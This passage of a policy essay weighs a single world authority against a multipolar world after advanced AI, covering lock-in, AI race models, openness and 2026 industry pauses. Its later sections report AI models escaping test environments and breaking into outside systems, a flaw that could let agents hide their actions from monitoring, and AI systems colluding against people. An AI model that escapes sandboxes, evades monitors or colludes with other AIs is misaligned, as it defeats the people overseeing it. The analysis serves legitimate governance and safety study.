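### Workers who can be copied

Another argument is that digital minds, meaning AI systems or emulated brains, might have experiences. If they do, their welfare matters, and competition could ruin it.

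A company that owns a digital worker can copy it for the price of the hardware and electricity. If a copy costs 1 dollar an hour to run and earns 20 dollars, the company and every competitor will keep making copies until the next one earns only 1 dollar. Each worker then earns just enough to cover its running costs, and only if it works as hard as it can. Economists call this a Malthusian condition, after Thomas Malthus, who thought that human populations would always grow until wages fell to subsistence.

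A humane government might require that digital minds get an hour of rest for every hour of work. If running a copy costs 1 dollar an hour, a copy that keeps running while it rests would cost 2 dollars per hour worked, while a company abroad could sell the same service for little more than 1. Bostrom expects production to move quickly to the most permissive country, because software crosses borders more easily than people do. Distance would matter only for very fast minds that could not tolerate signal delays. A singleton could apply the same rules everywhere and limit the number of copies.

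Human history offers only limited reassurance about how digital workers would fare under competition. Dasdan cites research showing that people in industrialised countries worked more than 3,000 hours a year in 1870 and about 1,800 by 2000, even though their countries were competing throughout. Wages also rose. But human workers were scarce because each takes about twenty years to raise, so employers who wanted more had to offer better terms. Employers of digital workers could produce a million more within hours.

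Perhaps the most productive digital workers would also be happy. Contented people often work well, and an owner choosing one mind to copy a billion times might pick one that loved its job. Bostrom, however, sees little reason to be confident that the most competitive programs would have the greatest well-being. Animals evolved pain because it was useful, and a program that felt nothing, or felt constant anxiety, might outperform one that enjoyed itself.

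A stronger objection is that a singleton could be just as cruel. A world dictator who wanted palaces or starships could run digital workers to exhaustion, and there would be no rival state to offer them anything better. The argument shows that a singleton would be able to protect digital minds, but whether it would want to depends on who controls it, and digital minds might have no say in that. Countries that cared about digital minds could also act without a singleton, for example by refusing to buy services from places that mistreat digital workers, which would work if those countries made up most of the market.

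### A race through space

In *Burning the Cosmic Commons*, Hanson (1998) modelled what might happen if many independent groups colonised space. In the model, colonies grow around stars and launch "seeds" towards more distant ones. Without enforceable property rights in unclaimed stars, the first to arrive takes everything. Most groups might prefer to settle down and enjoy what they have, but they would soon fall behind the frontier. Only groups whose strategies gave the highest sustainable average speed would stay near it.

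A small advantage in speed would let one group of space colonists reach new stars before another. If one group travels 1 percent faster, it will be 10,000 light years ahead by the time the slower group has covered a million, and it will have reached every new star in between. If the extra speed came from burning most of each star system's resources as fuel, the slower group would find only what was left. Most of the universe's resources would then be used up in the race to claim them. Hanson (2008) later wrote that the outcome depends on how strongly our descendants coordinate during a crucial era, and Bostrom lists preventing such a race among the advantages of a singleton.

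How bad the race would be depends on how far ships can travel in one journey. *Space races*, a paper from Oxford's Future of Humanity Institute, observes that Hanson's colonists make short hops, which gives the fastest many generations to outcompete the rest. If ships can cross very long distances in one journey, there are few generations and much less selection. Speed might also require few resources. A peaceful civilisation could devote 1% of its resources to sending ships early and live well on the other 99%, in which case the ruthless colonists would gain almost nothing by using up everything they have.

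A singleton might also form too late to help. In a 1998 exchange with the computer scientist Wei Dai, Hanson worked out that the resources needed to catch colonists who had got ahead of the wave of colonization would grow roughly exponentially with their lead. A singleton would therefore have to exist before the first ships left, or put enforcers among the colonists.

### The danger of a single failure

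One argument against a singleton is that governments sometimes turn bad, and a bad singleton would govern the whole civilisation. In a world of 200 states, there are still 199 others when one turns bad.

The risk that a government becomes a tyranny is not enough by itself to favor a multipolar world over a singleton. Suppose any government has a 20 percent chance of becoming a tyranny. In a world of ten equal states, on average two will become tyrannies, and a fifth of humanity will live under them. With a singleton, there is a 20 percent chance that everyone will live under a tyranny. A person who doesn't know where they will be born therefore faces the same risk in either world.

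Tyranny could be harder to end under a singleton because there would be no other states to limit the damage. Bostrom notes that in a multipolar world, other states may overtake a bad one economically, invade it or take in its refugees. Their inventions eventually reach it, and their example can inspire reform or revolution. About three million people left East Germany before its government built the Berlin Wall in 1961, and those who stayed could see on West German television how their neighbours lived. The regime fell in 1989. If a bad state in a multipolar world lasts 50 years on average and a bad singleton lasts 5,000, the singleton is a hundred times worse over the long run, even with an equal chance of going bad.

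These mechanisms are slow and can fail altogether. North Korea has remained a dictatorship for more than seventy years even though it borders a much richer and freer country where people speak the same language. Its nuclear weapons protect it from invasion, and strict border controls stop almost everyone from leaving. Advanced surveillance could let many more governments resist change in the same way, so outside correction may become less effective than it has been.

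Bostrom replies that a good singleton could deliberately keep many different societies within it. If some regions tried new economic systems or ways of life, others could learn from the results, and people could move between them. This answers the worry about stagnation quite well, but not the worry about tyranny, because the diversity would exist only while the central agency allowed it, and one that became tyrannical could end it. A region that could defend its independence against the central agency would be a rival power, and the world would no longer be a singleton.

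#### Making a regime permanent

Past tyrannies have also ended because their rulers died and their successors wanted something different. Lukas Finnveden, Jess Riedel and Carl Shulman argued in *AGI and Lock-In* (2022) that AI could prevent this kind of change. Lock-in means that a set of values or institutions stays in control for an extremely long time.

Later generations have to interpret a written constitution, and they can read it as they please. An AI could hold a much more detailed record of what its founders wanted and apply it to new situations. Its keepers could store identical copies in many places, compare them regularly and repair any that had changed. If AI systems also did the work of soldiers and officials, no human rebellion could interrupt them. Finnveden and his co-authors concluded that if most of the world's economic and military powers set up such an institution and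 gave it the means to defend itself, it could pursue its aims for millions of years, and perhaps trillions.

This claim is about what would be technically possible, and it assumes that somebody can make AI reliably pursue a chosen aim. Without a solution to this control problem, a ruler could not make his regime permanent. Lock-in also does not require a singleton, since several regimes that could not conquer one another might each become permanent, although competition between them would leave more room for change than a singleton would.

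Lock-in can also serve good values, for instance by making it impossible to restore slavery, but people are often wrong about which values are good. If the great powers of 1700 could have made their moral views permanent, slavery would still be legal across much of the world, and most of those who chose this would have thought it right. Even a well-meaning singleton therefore has a strong reason to keep its basic rules open to revision, though a would-be tyrant could exploit each rule it leaves open.

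### Whether many AI systems would check one another

A multipolar world might contain many superintelligent systems with comparable abilities. If one tried to harm people, the others could stop it. Whether they would be able to may matter more for human safety than anything else in the debate.

Kirk-Giannini and Goldstein use a thought experiment to argue that a world with many superintelligences is safer than one ruled by a single system. Suppose each new superintelligence has a 10 percent chance of having values aligned with humanity's. If one system defeats all the others, humanity has a 10 percent chance of an aligned ruler. If a large population of systems survives, about a tenth of them will be aligned. The two philosophers argue that these aligned systems can advocate for people, and that weak parties can gain influence by joining coalitions, as small states do. For example, people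 who could not defeat either of two superintelligences might still decide which of them won.

The result depends on whether the systems' flaws are independent, and on whether humanity needs one powerful friendly system or no powerful hostile ones. The thought experiment leaves out both factors. The table shows the chance of a good outcome in an invented case with twenty systems.

| Situation | 10% chance that each is aligned | 90% chance that each is aligned |
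|---|---|---|
| One system rules | 10% | 90% |
| Twenty independent systems, one friend is enough | 88% | Nearly 100% |
| Twenty independent systems, one enemy is fatal | Nearly 0% | 12% |
| Twenty systems that are all aligned or all misaligned | 10% | 90% |

The argument that many AI systems are safer than one depends on the balance between offence and defence, as does the argument for a singleton. If defence is easy, one safe system is enough to protect against unsafe ones, but if attack is easy, one unsafe system can be fatal. The argument for many systems also weakens as engineers get better at alignment. When each system has a 90 percent chance of being safe, adding more brings little benefit if defence is easy and great danger if it is not.

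Bostrom doubts that the systems would be independent, because those copied from one design, or from slightly different versions of it, might all contain the same flaw. He also points out that having several AI systems does not guarantee that any will act for humans. Early modern humans competed fiercely with one another, but this did not save the other human species that lived alongside them.

Even AI systems with different goals could cooperate against people. Programs that can read each other's code might be able to verify that neither will cheat, an assurance human conspirators can never have. Some supporters of a multipolar future see this ability as a great advantage, because AI negotiators could find, agree on and guarantee bargains far more easily than people can. Independent powers might then solve their coordination problems without a singleton. But this benefit carries some of the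 same risk, because a technology that lets AI systems make binding promises on behalf of their owners also lets them make binding promises to each other.

Systems might also interact in ways that cause unintended harm. In the Flash Crash of 6 May 2010, automated trading helped wipe out hundreds of billions of dollars in American share value within minutes, and most of the losses were reversed almost as fast. The programs involved were very simple. More sophisticated systems may interact badly in new ways, and a power grid or a food supply may be harder to restore than share prices.

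Finally, a multipolar world may have nobody to keep order. Companies compete for customers by offering good deals because a state stops them from robbing the customers instead. If the AI systems were stronger than any state, Bostrom suggests, people might be more like the small principalities of seventeenth-century Europe, which sought safety by attaching themselves to a strong coalition. Much of Germany was devastated in that century while larger powers fought over it. Kirk-Giannini and Goldstein concede that humanity could become a "civilian casualty" of long wars between AI systems. They accept that gambling once on a single system might be safer if such wars were likely enough, but on balance they still prefer many systems.

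Preferring a multipolar world is reasonable if the AI systems really are different, defence can sometimes succeed, and wars are rare. A single cautious developer could try to build several different, balanced systems, but it would have little reason to give any of them goals that conflicted with its own. Separate developers would more naturally have different goals, though not necessarily different methods.

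### Failure without a villain

In *What Multipolar Failure Looks Like* (2021), the AI researcher Andrew Critch described how a multipolar world could be dangerous even if nobody attacks and no AI rebels. In one of his stories, companies begin to let AI systems manage them. The companies that keep people in charge make decisions more slowly and lose business to those that don't. Automated mines supply automated factories, which supply other automated companies, and after a while no person understands the whole system well enough to steer it. Eventually the system uses up resources that people need to live, such as clean water and breathable air.

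No company in the story intends the outcome, and each AI does roughly what its owners asked for. Critch argues that replacing any one company would change nothing, because another would take over its role. To prevent the outcome, people would have to change how the companies compete.

In Critch's story, each AI serves its owner, but the owners fail to agree on limits that would keep them from suffocating. They would have years to notice the danger and could ask their AI systems to help them negotiate. But noticing may not be enough, as climate change shows. Governments have known about it for decades and have reduced emissions much more slowly than most of them say they should, because each would like the others to bear the burden.

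*Gradual Disempowerment* (2025), by Jan Kulveit, Raymond Douglas and their colleagues, makes a broader version of the argument. Dependence on other people has restrained dictators, and the paper argues that it restrains economies and cultures too. Companies need workers and customers, and ideas spread only if people adopt them. As AI takes over these roles, the pressure to serve human interests weakens, even without a coup. The losses also reinforce each other. A company that no longer needs workers can spend its profits on lobbying for laws that suit it, and a government that no longer depends on its citizens has less reason to refuse.

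People might not feel they were losing anything. Suppose companies run entirely by AI begin with 1 percent of the economy and grow by 10 percent a year, while companies run by people grow by 3 percent. After 70 years the two groups are equal in size, and the human-run group is nearly eight times its original size. Everybody has become richer, but AI now controls half the economy.

The usual objection is that people who own property and have votes do not need to work. Pensioners in rich countries are comfortable and politically powerful, although most produce nothing. But they live among working people who expect to become pensioners themselves, and under governments that depend on those workers. Nobody has seen a society in which everyone was retired and the economy, police and army ran without them. Human ownership could last in such a society if AI systems respected the law and people kept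 the power to change it. Kulveit and his colleagues give strong reasons to doubt that this would happen by itself, but they have not shown that it could not.

A singleton could stop the competition that drives these processes. For example, it could require people to approve every major decision, and no rival would gain by ignoring the rule. But a singleton run by AI would need people no more than the companies in Critch's story do, and it would have no competitors who might seek people's support. Gradual disempowerment is a problem in any order where those in power don't need everyone else.

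### Why the verdict depends on values

Two people could agree on every probability and still disagree about which outcome is better, especially if they give different weight to people who do not yet exist.

If future generations count as much as the present one, existential risk matters most, because far more people could live in the future than are alive today. Bostrom uses the term for the risk that intelligent life from Earth dies out or permanently loses most of its potential. In his 2016 report, he wrote that reducing the chance of a singleton "might be catastrophic" from this point of view, since a world that cannot coordinate might eventually destroy itself.

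People who care mainly about those now alive may reach the opposite conclusion, for a reason Bostrom gives in a footnote. A future civilisation's resources could be astronomically large, and each additional unit of wealth improves a person's life less than the one before. The Milky Way has at least 100 billion stars, so dividing them equally among the 8 billion people alive today would give each person about a dozen. Those first dozen stars would improve a person's life enormously, and having a thousand instead would add little. A self-interested person should therefore care much more about getting some share than about getting a large one, and should prefer a world in which power, and with it the benefits of AI, is widely spread.

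Suppose humanity has a 90 percent chance of surviving under a singleton and an 80 percent chance in a multipolar world. Suppose also that a singleton has a 50 percent chance of sharing its wealth, while the powers of a multipolar world are sure to share theirs. An ordinary person alive today then has a 45 percent chance of receiving a share under the singleton and an 80 percent chance in the multipolar world. Someone who cares only whether civilisation survives would still choose the singleton.

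In this second comparison, every surviving civilisation counts as equally good. But if a singleton that refuses to share also locks in a cruel or empty future, it permanently destroys most of humanity's potential, which Bostrom defines as an existential catastrophe. The singleton's chance of avoiding existential catastrophe then falls to 45 percent, and concern for future generations favours the multipolar world after all. That concern supports a singleton only for someone who thinks the singleton would probably be good. Bostrom never says how likely he thinks a good singleton is, so his judgement on this point is hard to assess.

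Other values matter too. Some people think self-government is worth having even if a distant authority would govern better. Bostrom accepts that they may reasonably value living in a sovereign state, but thinks many of them would give it up to avoid something like a nuclear holocaust. Someone who counts the welfare of digital minds will worry more about unlimited copying, and someone who gives no weight to events millions of years from now can ignore the race through space.

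There is also a case for waiting to form a singleton, since a permanent one could not be undone. Suppose a singleton formed today would have a 40 percent chance of being bad, and a century of experience and negotiation would halve that chance. If a bad singleton is as bad as extinction, waiting is worthwhile as long as the chance of destruction during the century is below 25 percent. Waiting would therefore be right at an annual risk of 0.1 percent, which adds up to less than 10 percent over a century, but wrong at 0.5 percent, which adds up to 39 percent.

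## How openness changes the race to advanced AI

What developers publish affects the odds of a singleton or a multipolar world. Bostrom claims that openness makes both a singleton and capture by a small group less likely. This claim depends on openness narrowing the gap between competing developers. His main worry is that developers in a close race cannot slow down for safety without falling behind.

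### What a developer can share

AI developers can be open in several ways, and to different degrees in each. Bostrom observes that even the most open laboratories of 2016 could have gone further, for example by installing webcams and microphones so that outsiders could follow research conversations. His argument about the race mainly concerns openness about science and source code, and other kinds of openness have different effects.

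| What the developer shares | Effect on the race |
|---|---|
| Scientific findings and source code | Tightens it, because rivals can build the same system |
| Data | Tightens it if the data helps AI research in general, but many data sets suit only one application |
| Weights | Tightens it, though rivals get a finished model without the recipe |
| Safety methods | Hardly changes it, unless the methods reveal how the system works |
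| Capabilities and forecasts | Could calm it or intensify it |
| Goals, plans and governance | Eases it if rivals see that they would benefit from the developer's success |

Krakovna (2016), in *Clopen AI*, thinks papers and data are safer to release than code, because it is hard to rebuild a working system from a paper. She suggests that developers publish the code that defines an AI's goals and withhold the code that makes it good at achieving them. This would work better for a program with an explicit objective than for today's language models, whose behaviour comes largely from training.

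Bostrom expects openness about capabilities to make nationalisation more likely, because a government that can see how far a laboratory has got knows when to step in. Publishing code makes nationalisation less likely, since it spreads AI development across many places and countries and leaves less for a government to seize.

Bostrom did not treat weights as a separate kind of openness. Released weights come without the training recipe, but that will matter less if AI takes over AI research. A company that released the weights of a good automated researcher would give its rivals as many such researchers as their chips could run. Nobody could pull the weights back afterwards, and *The Great AI Rift*, a 2026 opinion piece from NDTV, cites a warning to that effect from OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman.

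### Why openness narrows the gap

Bostrom's argument has five steps:

1. AI developers differ in their algorithms, their compute and their data.
2. If they all publish their algorithms, only compute and data still separate them.
3. More developers can then build AI close to the best in the world.
4. With more developers near the frontier, it is less likely that one can monopolise the benefits of advanced AI.
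5. It is also less likely that one can dominate the rest and form a singleton.

The fourth step is Elon Musk's 2015 argument for empowering as many people as possible, because then there would be "not any one person or a small set of individuals" with an AI superpower.

Openness narrows the gap between competitors when the same one leads in both compute and algorithms, but it can widen the gap when a laboratory with less compute keeps up only because its algorithms are better. Suppose performance is proportional to compute multiplied by the efficiency of the algorithms. A company with four times its rival's compute and algorithms four times as efficient has a sixteenfold advantage, which falls to fourfold if it publishes its algorithms. If instead a small laboratory has algorithms four times as efficient and its rival has four times the compute, the two are level until the laboratory publishes.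 The rival is then four times as strong.

The effect of openness also depends on who publishes. If the leader publishes, its rivals catch up. If only the followers publish, the leader can add their discoveries to its own secrets, as Kokotajlo argued, and its lead grows.

Even when the leader publishes everything, rivals need time to copy it, and Bostrom notes that this delay gives the inventor a brief monopoly. That monopoly could be valuable during an intelligence explosion. In the earlier example of progress at ten times the old rate, the leader still had 6.8 times the effective compute of a rival that needed a month to copy each advance.

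An economic objection to the third step is that companies may be unable to profit from ideas they cannot keep to themselves, which would give them less reason to fund the research. Openness might therefore enable more developers to build frontier AI but leave fewer willing to pay for it.

Bostrom replies that companies would still have some incentives to do research if they shared the results. Research helps keep their own staff skilled, and they can sell things that a free idea makes more valuable, such as technical support. He thinks one laboratory's voluntary openness would probably speed up progress, but he cannot tell whether a rule that pushed everyone towards openness would do the same. In either case, the extra contenders would have to be rich, because free instructions for a billion-dollar training run are of little use to a laboratory with a million dollars.

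The fourth step is sound if no developer has most of the world's compute. Bostrom adds an exception for the case where enough hardware for very capable AI already exists and only a final insight is missing. Published research could then let a small group find that insight and take control of the future.

The fifth step depends on how the singleton would form. Openness clearly makes conquest harder, because a developer with many close rivals is unlikely to gain a decisive strategic advantage over all of them. Its effect on a singleton formed by agreement is less clear.

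More contenders make a negotiated singleton harder because more of them have to agree. If each has an independent 90 percent chance of accepting a deal, two will both accept 81 percent of the time, and ten will all accept only 35 percent of the time. Bostrom also expects coordination to be easier if few actors have advanced AI at first. But openness would also make the contenders more equal, which helps negotiations because fewer of them would expect better terms by waiting. The fear created by a close race may also make a central authority more attractive. On balance, openness probably makes a negotiated singleton less likely too, but the case for this is much weaker than the case that it makes a singleton by conquest less likely.

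### What a close race costs

The leading developer can use its lead to make its AI safe. Bostrom imagines a case where the last part of the safety work takes six months and can begin only when the rest of the system is finished. A developer nine months ahead could do this work and still be first, but one that was only a month ahead would finish five months behind a rival that skipped it.

More rivals make it more likely that at least one is willing to proceed without safeguards, even if most are not. If each rival independently has a 10 percent chance of being willing, the chance that at least one is willing is 19 percent with two rivals and 88 percent with twenty.

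Safety can also make an AI less effective. Bostrom's example is a safe AI that runs a hundred times slower than an unsafe one. If effective compute grows tenfold a year, that handicap is equivalent to two years of progress, and no leading developer has recently been two years ahead. Precautions in use today are a much smaller handicap. According to Profil's *OpenAI на 2 недели приостановила обучение мощных моделей по соображениям безопасности*, OpenAI estimates that monitoring its most capable models takes about 20 percent as much compute as the models themselves use. At the same growth rate, that is equivalent to about four weeks of progress, enough to put a company with a two-week lead behind but not one with a four-month lead.

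Openness also has some safety benefits, because outside experts can study a system's dangers only if they have access to it. Bostrom suggests that safety work needs outsiders more than other AI research does. Developers can more easily fool themselves about a system's safety than about its performance, which they can test every day. But outsiders may need only supervised access to the system, while rivals gain most from the training recipe. A developer can therefore get much of the safety benefit without giving away its lead.

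### *Racing to the Precipice*

Armstrong, Bostrom and Shulman (2013), in *Racing to the Precipice*, built a small mathematical model of a race in which n teams compete to build the first advanced AI. Each team has a random capability c between 0 and μ and chooses a safety level s, from 0 for no precautions to 1 for complete safety. Precautions slow a team down, so its score is c − s, and the team with the highest score wins. The winner's AI works as intended with probability s and otherwise causes a disaster.

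A team values its own success at 1, a disaster at 0 and a rival's success at 1 − e, where e stands for enmity. A team with e = 0 does not care who wins, while one with e = 1 considers a rival's success as bad as a disaster.

The number μ measures how much skill matters compared with taking risks. If μ is 10, a team that abandons every precaution adds only 1 to a score that depends mostly on skill. If μ is 0.1, taking risks matters far more than skill.

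Each team picks the safety level that is best for it, given what the others pick. When no team knows anyone's capability, including its own, the calculation is short. If a team cuts its safety by a tiny amount ε, its chance of winning rises by ε/μ, and winning is worth es more to it than losing to an equally careful rival. The cut also adds ε to the risk of disaster if the team wins, which happens with probability 1/n. Teams stop cutting when the gain equals the cost:

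es/μ = 1/n, so s = μ/(en), up to a maximum of 1.

Safety therefore falls as the number of teams or the enmity between them rises.

Teams may instead know their own capability but nobody else's. A team of capability c then chooses s = c/(en − e + 1), again up to 1, so weaker teams take more risk. If every team knows every capability, a leader with a margin of Δ over the second team chooses s = Δ/e. At that level the second team no longer gains by taking more risk, and a leader that is barely ahead takes almost no precautions.

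The table applies the formulas of Armstrong and colleagues to a race with μ = 2 and shows the chance of disaster.

| What teams know | 2 teams, e = 1 | 5 teams, e = 1 | 2 teams, e = 0.5 | 5 teams, e = 0.5 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Nobody's capability | 0% | 60% | 0% | 20% |
| Only their own | 33% | 67% | 19% | 44% |
| Everybody's | 42% | 67% | 23% | 45% |

In this model, more teams, more enmity and more knowledge of capabilities generally increase the danger, but there are exceptions. Extra teams make the race safer when skill matters a great deal and teams know only their own capability. With the importance of skill (μ) at 10 and enmity (e) at 1, the risk falls from 1.3 percent with two teams to 0.5 percent with five, because only weak teams take risks and the best of five is rarely weak. Public knowledge of capabilities can be safer than private knowledge when skill matters little and enmity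 is low. With two teams and both μ and e at 0.5, the risk is 67 percent if capabilities are public and 78 percent if they are private.

Publishing algorithms would let more teams compete and make their capabilities more similar, which amounts to a smaller μ. Suppose it raised the number of teams from two to five and halved μ from 2 to 1. With full enmity and public capabilities, the risk would rise from 42 to 83 percent. But if the teams also trusted each other to share the benefits, so that enmity fell from 1 to 0.2, the risk would be 39 percent, slightly less than at the start. Bostrom's fear about close races assumes that openness does much more to make the teams' capabilities similar than to reduce the enmity between them.

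The model is too simple for its percentages to be forecasts. Armstrong and his colleagues use it to suggest encouraging teams to merge, which would reduce the risk that a careless team wins but leave fewer groups in control of advanced AI.

#### Does knowing more make a race more dangerous?

In *Racing to the Precipice*, the highest score always wins. Emery-Xu, Park and Trager (2023), in *Uncertainty, Information, and Risk in International Technology Races*, add luck, so a higher score only makes victory more likely. They found that a race is safer when rivals know each other's capabilities than when each knows only its own, unless a small lead almost guarantees victory. Rivals compete less intensely when they discover that they are far apart, but cut corners on safety when they discover that they are close.

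The race for the atomic bomb shows how ignorance can drive a race. The American government did not know how little progress Germany had made, and Emery-Xu and colleagues think this is partly why it put development ahead of safety. Albert Einstein later said he would have done nothing for the bomb if he had known the Germans would fail. Openness about capabilities can therefore make a race less intense when one side is far ahead. It is less likely to help if everyone has also published their algorithms, because the rivals would then be close and openness would reveal this.

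A close race is not always more dangerous than an unequal one. Emery-Xu and his colleagues cite an earlier model in which a wider gap increases the risk between bitter enemies and reduces it between milder rivals. *Falling Behind Drives Unsafe Development in an Idealised AI Race Experiment* (2026) reports an experiment in which people played a race and could develop a technology safely or unsafely. Those who were behind were more likely to choose the unsafe option. If laboratories behave in the same way, openness would make the leader less careful but could make some of its pursuers more careful. A game played by volunteers is weak evidence about companies, but it suggests that Bostrom gives too little attention to the laggards.

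A leader could also use its technology to persuade a rival to leave the race. In *The IAEA Solution*, a leader shares some discoveries with a laggard in return for the laggard's agreement not to pursue a dangerous kind of technology. *Industrial Policy for Advanced AI* (2023) reports that the leader has a reason to offer this deal only if the two are not too close in capability. A leader that had already published all its discoveries could not make such a deal, because it would have nothing left to offer.

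### Would publishing everything end the race?

Complete openness might have the opposite effect from the one Bostrom fears. *Prizes, Shared Hazard, and the Speed of Frontier AI* (Gan, 2026) models laboratories that compete for commercial leadership while sharing the risk of catastrophe. Each laboratory races because arriving earlier improves its chance of winning and because it bears only part of the danger that its speed creates. As a result, a laboratory in a three-way race accepts another month of delay only if the delay removes 33 times as much danger as it would have to remove under a rule binding all three.

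In Gan's main example, three racing laboratories take 18 months to get from AI that automates programming to AI that surpasses human scientists in every field, with a 75 percent chance of catastrophe. Both figures come from a scenario by the AI Futures Project, a forecasting group, and Gan does not offer them as estimates. A shared rule that maximised the laboratories' joint profits would stretch the 18 months to 69 and cut the risk to 6 percent. In the model, the risk is 53 percent with two racing laboratories and 81 percent with four, which supports the fear that more contenders make the race more dangerous.

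But if every laboratory publishes every finding immediately, Gan's laboratories slow down to the pace of the common rule. No laboratory can get ahead, so none is rewarded for speed. Each discovery also moves every laboratory forward, so each one bears the full effect of any danger it adds.

Gan lists three ways real openness falls short of this ideal: laboratories publish after a delay, which restores a head start; they keep some research private; and their published findings also reach foreign rivals, which the model leaves out. The model also gives every laboratory the same chance of winning once all findings are public. In practice the one with the most chips would have an advantage, so companies might race to build data centres instead.

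Bostrom is concerned with the partial openness that companies have practised, where more rivals can compete and a small lead is still an advantage. Gan's result applies only when leads are impossible. If both are right, moving from secrecy to partial openness could make the race more dangerous, and only the last step to complete openness, which no developer has come close to taking, would make it safer.

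Openness about whether a company is still racing could slow the race without giving away any technology. *Racing to Ruin* (Fudenberg and Koh, 2026) models two companies whose progress raises the chance of a disaster that would ruin both. Once the danger is large enough compared with the profits, each wants to stop if and only if the other does. If each can see at once whether the other has stopped, neither goes beyond a certain point, because the first to stop knows that its rival will follow. If they find out too slowly, both may keep racing until disaster strikes.

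Fudenberg and Koh find that even companies that can observe each other will keep racing until disaster if each thinks its rival is probably the kind that never stops. At intermediate levels of trust, faster news about a rival can even do harm, because it tempts each company to wait for the other to stop first. At Davos in January 2026, Demis Hassabis of Google DeepMind said he thought he would support a pause if he knew that every competitor would pause too. Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, agreed, but said it was very hard to have an enforceable agreement.

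Racing may also make AI development less open. Rendall and colleagues expect an AI race to encourage secrecy, which would make it harder to debate the risks publicly. Laboratories working in secret would have no good way to tell whether their rivals had slowed down.

### Pausing in practice: 2026

Until a month after Davos, Anthropic was committed to pausing development and deployment if it could not put adequate protections in place before its models reached the next level of danger, as GovAI's *Anthropic’s RSP v3.0* explains. Version 3.0 of Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy* (2026), which took effect on 24 February, removed that commitment.

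Under the new policy, whether Anthropic delays development depends on its competitors. Tech Newsday's *Anthropic drops binding AI safety pledge in revised policy* reports that the company would consider slowing down if it had a "significant lead" or strong evidence that all developers of highly capable models were taking robust precautions. If rivals were advancing with weaker protections, it would "not necessarily delay". Semafor's *Anthropic eases AI safety restrictions to avoid slowing development* quotes one executive as explaining that unilateral commitments made no sense "if competitors are blazing ahead".

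This is close to Bostrom's prediction ten years earlier that a leader in a tight race would give up the option of pausing. However, competition may not have been the only pressure on Anthropic. The change coincided with a meeting at which, according to Tech Newsday, the company was reportedly told to relax its safeguards on military use or risk losing a $200 million Pentagon contract. The race was also tight even though Anthropic and its main American rivals kept their best models closed, and Anthropic still did not have a large enough lead to feel free to stop.

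Yet between July and October, both OpenAI and Anthropic paused some work. In July, OpenAI's models escaped from an isolated test environment and broke into Hugging Face, a platform where developers share AI models. In August, OpenAI announced that it had paused some training of its powerful models for two weeks. Profil reported that OpenAI's largest planned training run was still on hold, while smaller runs continued so that the company could test its new safeguards. OpenAI restarted the large run on 28 August, according to its post *Path to Astra* (2026).

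Anthropic's pause overlapped with OpenAI's. On 30 July, Anthropic disclosed that its models had breached three organisations during misconfigured security tests, Anadolu Agency reported. On 31 August, in *Improving our alignment and security efforts*, it announced that it had halted external cyber evaluations and paused its higher-risk training environments for several weeks.

OpenAI stopped again on 20 September, this time suspending training of its most capable models, after a research model used a configuration error to get limited access to the internet. It then set teams of AI agents to break out of its test environments, and they found previously unknown flaws. The company said it resumed training on 1 October after an 11-day pause, according to Asianet Newsable's *OpenAI Resumes Advanced AI Training Following Security Strengthenings*. It now trains these models with stored copies of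 web pages instead of live internet access, according to The Hans India's *OpenAI resumes AI training without live internet*.

The repairs may not be complete. In a review earlier in the year, METR and another evaluator, Redwood Research, had found several weaknesses in OpenAI's internal systems, including one that could have let agents keep hundreds of their actions from being monitored. OpenAI told the evaluators that it had patched every flaw affecting its production safeguards, but they had not verified this (The Straits Times, *OpenAI resumes frontier AI training after security overhaul*, 2026).

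These cases contradict the strongest version of Bostrom's claim, that no leader in a tight race can pause at all. OpenAI stopped important work twice in two months and was still among the leaders when it launched GPT-6.2 Astra in November. But the pauses, of two weeks and 11 days, add up to only 25 days, about a seventh of the six months in his example. If effective compute grows tenfold a year, losing 25 days of progress creates a gap of about 17 percent, which a company can make up.

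OpenAI also had selfish reasons to stop. A company whose agents break into other people's computers may face lawsuits, angry customers and new regulation. Bostrom's harder case is a precaution against a disaster that has not yet happened, where the company would bear all the losses from the delay and the rest of the world would get most of the benefit. The pauses of 2026 followed specific incidents, and the companies ended or limited them by fixing specific faults. These pauses therefore provide little evidence about whether a leader would wait six months for a safety method that nobody had yet invented.

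### Openness that can be withdrawn

Since the drawbacks of openness are greatest at the end of the race, a developer could publish its work now and stop later. Bostrom considers this option attractive if very advanced AI is far off, because anything published today would have spread by then even if kept secret. The developer would get the immediate benefits of openness and could still protect its lead near the end.

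A developer's promise to share the benefits of advanced AI is credible only if the developer will still want to keep it when the time comes, or cannot break it. If a company can stop publishing just before its work becomes decisive, rivals can foresee this, and its earlier openness gives them no reason to expect a share. Their enmity stays high, and in the model in *Racing to the Precipice*, enmity makes teams cut their own precautions.

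An irreversible promise would solve that problem, but the developer could then no longer close its research for safety reasons. Bostrom mentions that a strong culture of openness, or commitments that are hard to back out of, might lock sharing in. Krakovna points out that outsiders can hardly verify how much of its technical work a company is sharing. A company could therefore appear open while keeping its best ideas to itself.

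Weights are an exception, since their release is irreversible. But releasing one model's weights doesn't commit the developer to releasing the next model's. If effective compute grows tenfold a year, a model that was the best in the world when its weights came out will have been trained with only a tenth of the effective compute of the best model a year later.

OpenAI's history shows how easily a developer can withdraw from openness. In its 2018 charter, OpenAI qualified the promises it had made at its launch, saying it expected safety and security concerns to reduce its publishing. In 2023, it left the model's size, hardware and training method out of its technical report on GPT-4, citing competition and safety. Its founders could have accepted safety as a reason, but a commitment to share would have had to withstand competition. OpenAI released open-weight models in 2025, but it keeps its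 best systems behind a paid service, as NDTV notes.

Meta has switched between open and closed releases. It built goodwill among developers with its open-weight Llama models, then launched its new flagship, Muse Spark, as a closed model in April 2026. On 10 August it released Muse Glimmer, a smaller open-weight model with 30 billion parameters, and promised to release Spark's weights too. Meta's chief executive, Mark Zuckerberg, argued in an accompanying essay that concentrating AI in a few companies was dangerous. An NDTV columnist points out that Meta earns its money from advertising, so giving weights away costs it little and hurts rivals that charge for their models.

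Meta's promise is more believable for now because keeping it serves that commercial interest. Meta might break the promise if it had a model that could give it a large lead over everyone else, because keeping the weights private could then be worth far more than hurting its rivals by releasing them. Its return to open weights is evidence that closing is not always permanent, but competitors can't rely much on a policy that changed twice in a few months.

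Developers can share the benefits of AI in ways that are harder to undo. Bostrom suggests that they set up joint research ventures and hold stock in each other, so that each profits from a rival's success. A company that owned a fifth of its main competitor would lose less by coming second, even if it never saw the competitor's code. Such holdings spread profits among the companies but do not by themselves benefit people who own no shares.

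Openness may be more dependable when several companies release strong models. If five developers do so and each has an independent 50 percent chance of continuing, the chance that at least one will is 97 percent. But their decisions may not be independent. A new law could stop them all. So could the belief that the next model would be decisive, since each developer would then have the same reason to keep its weights private.

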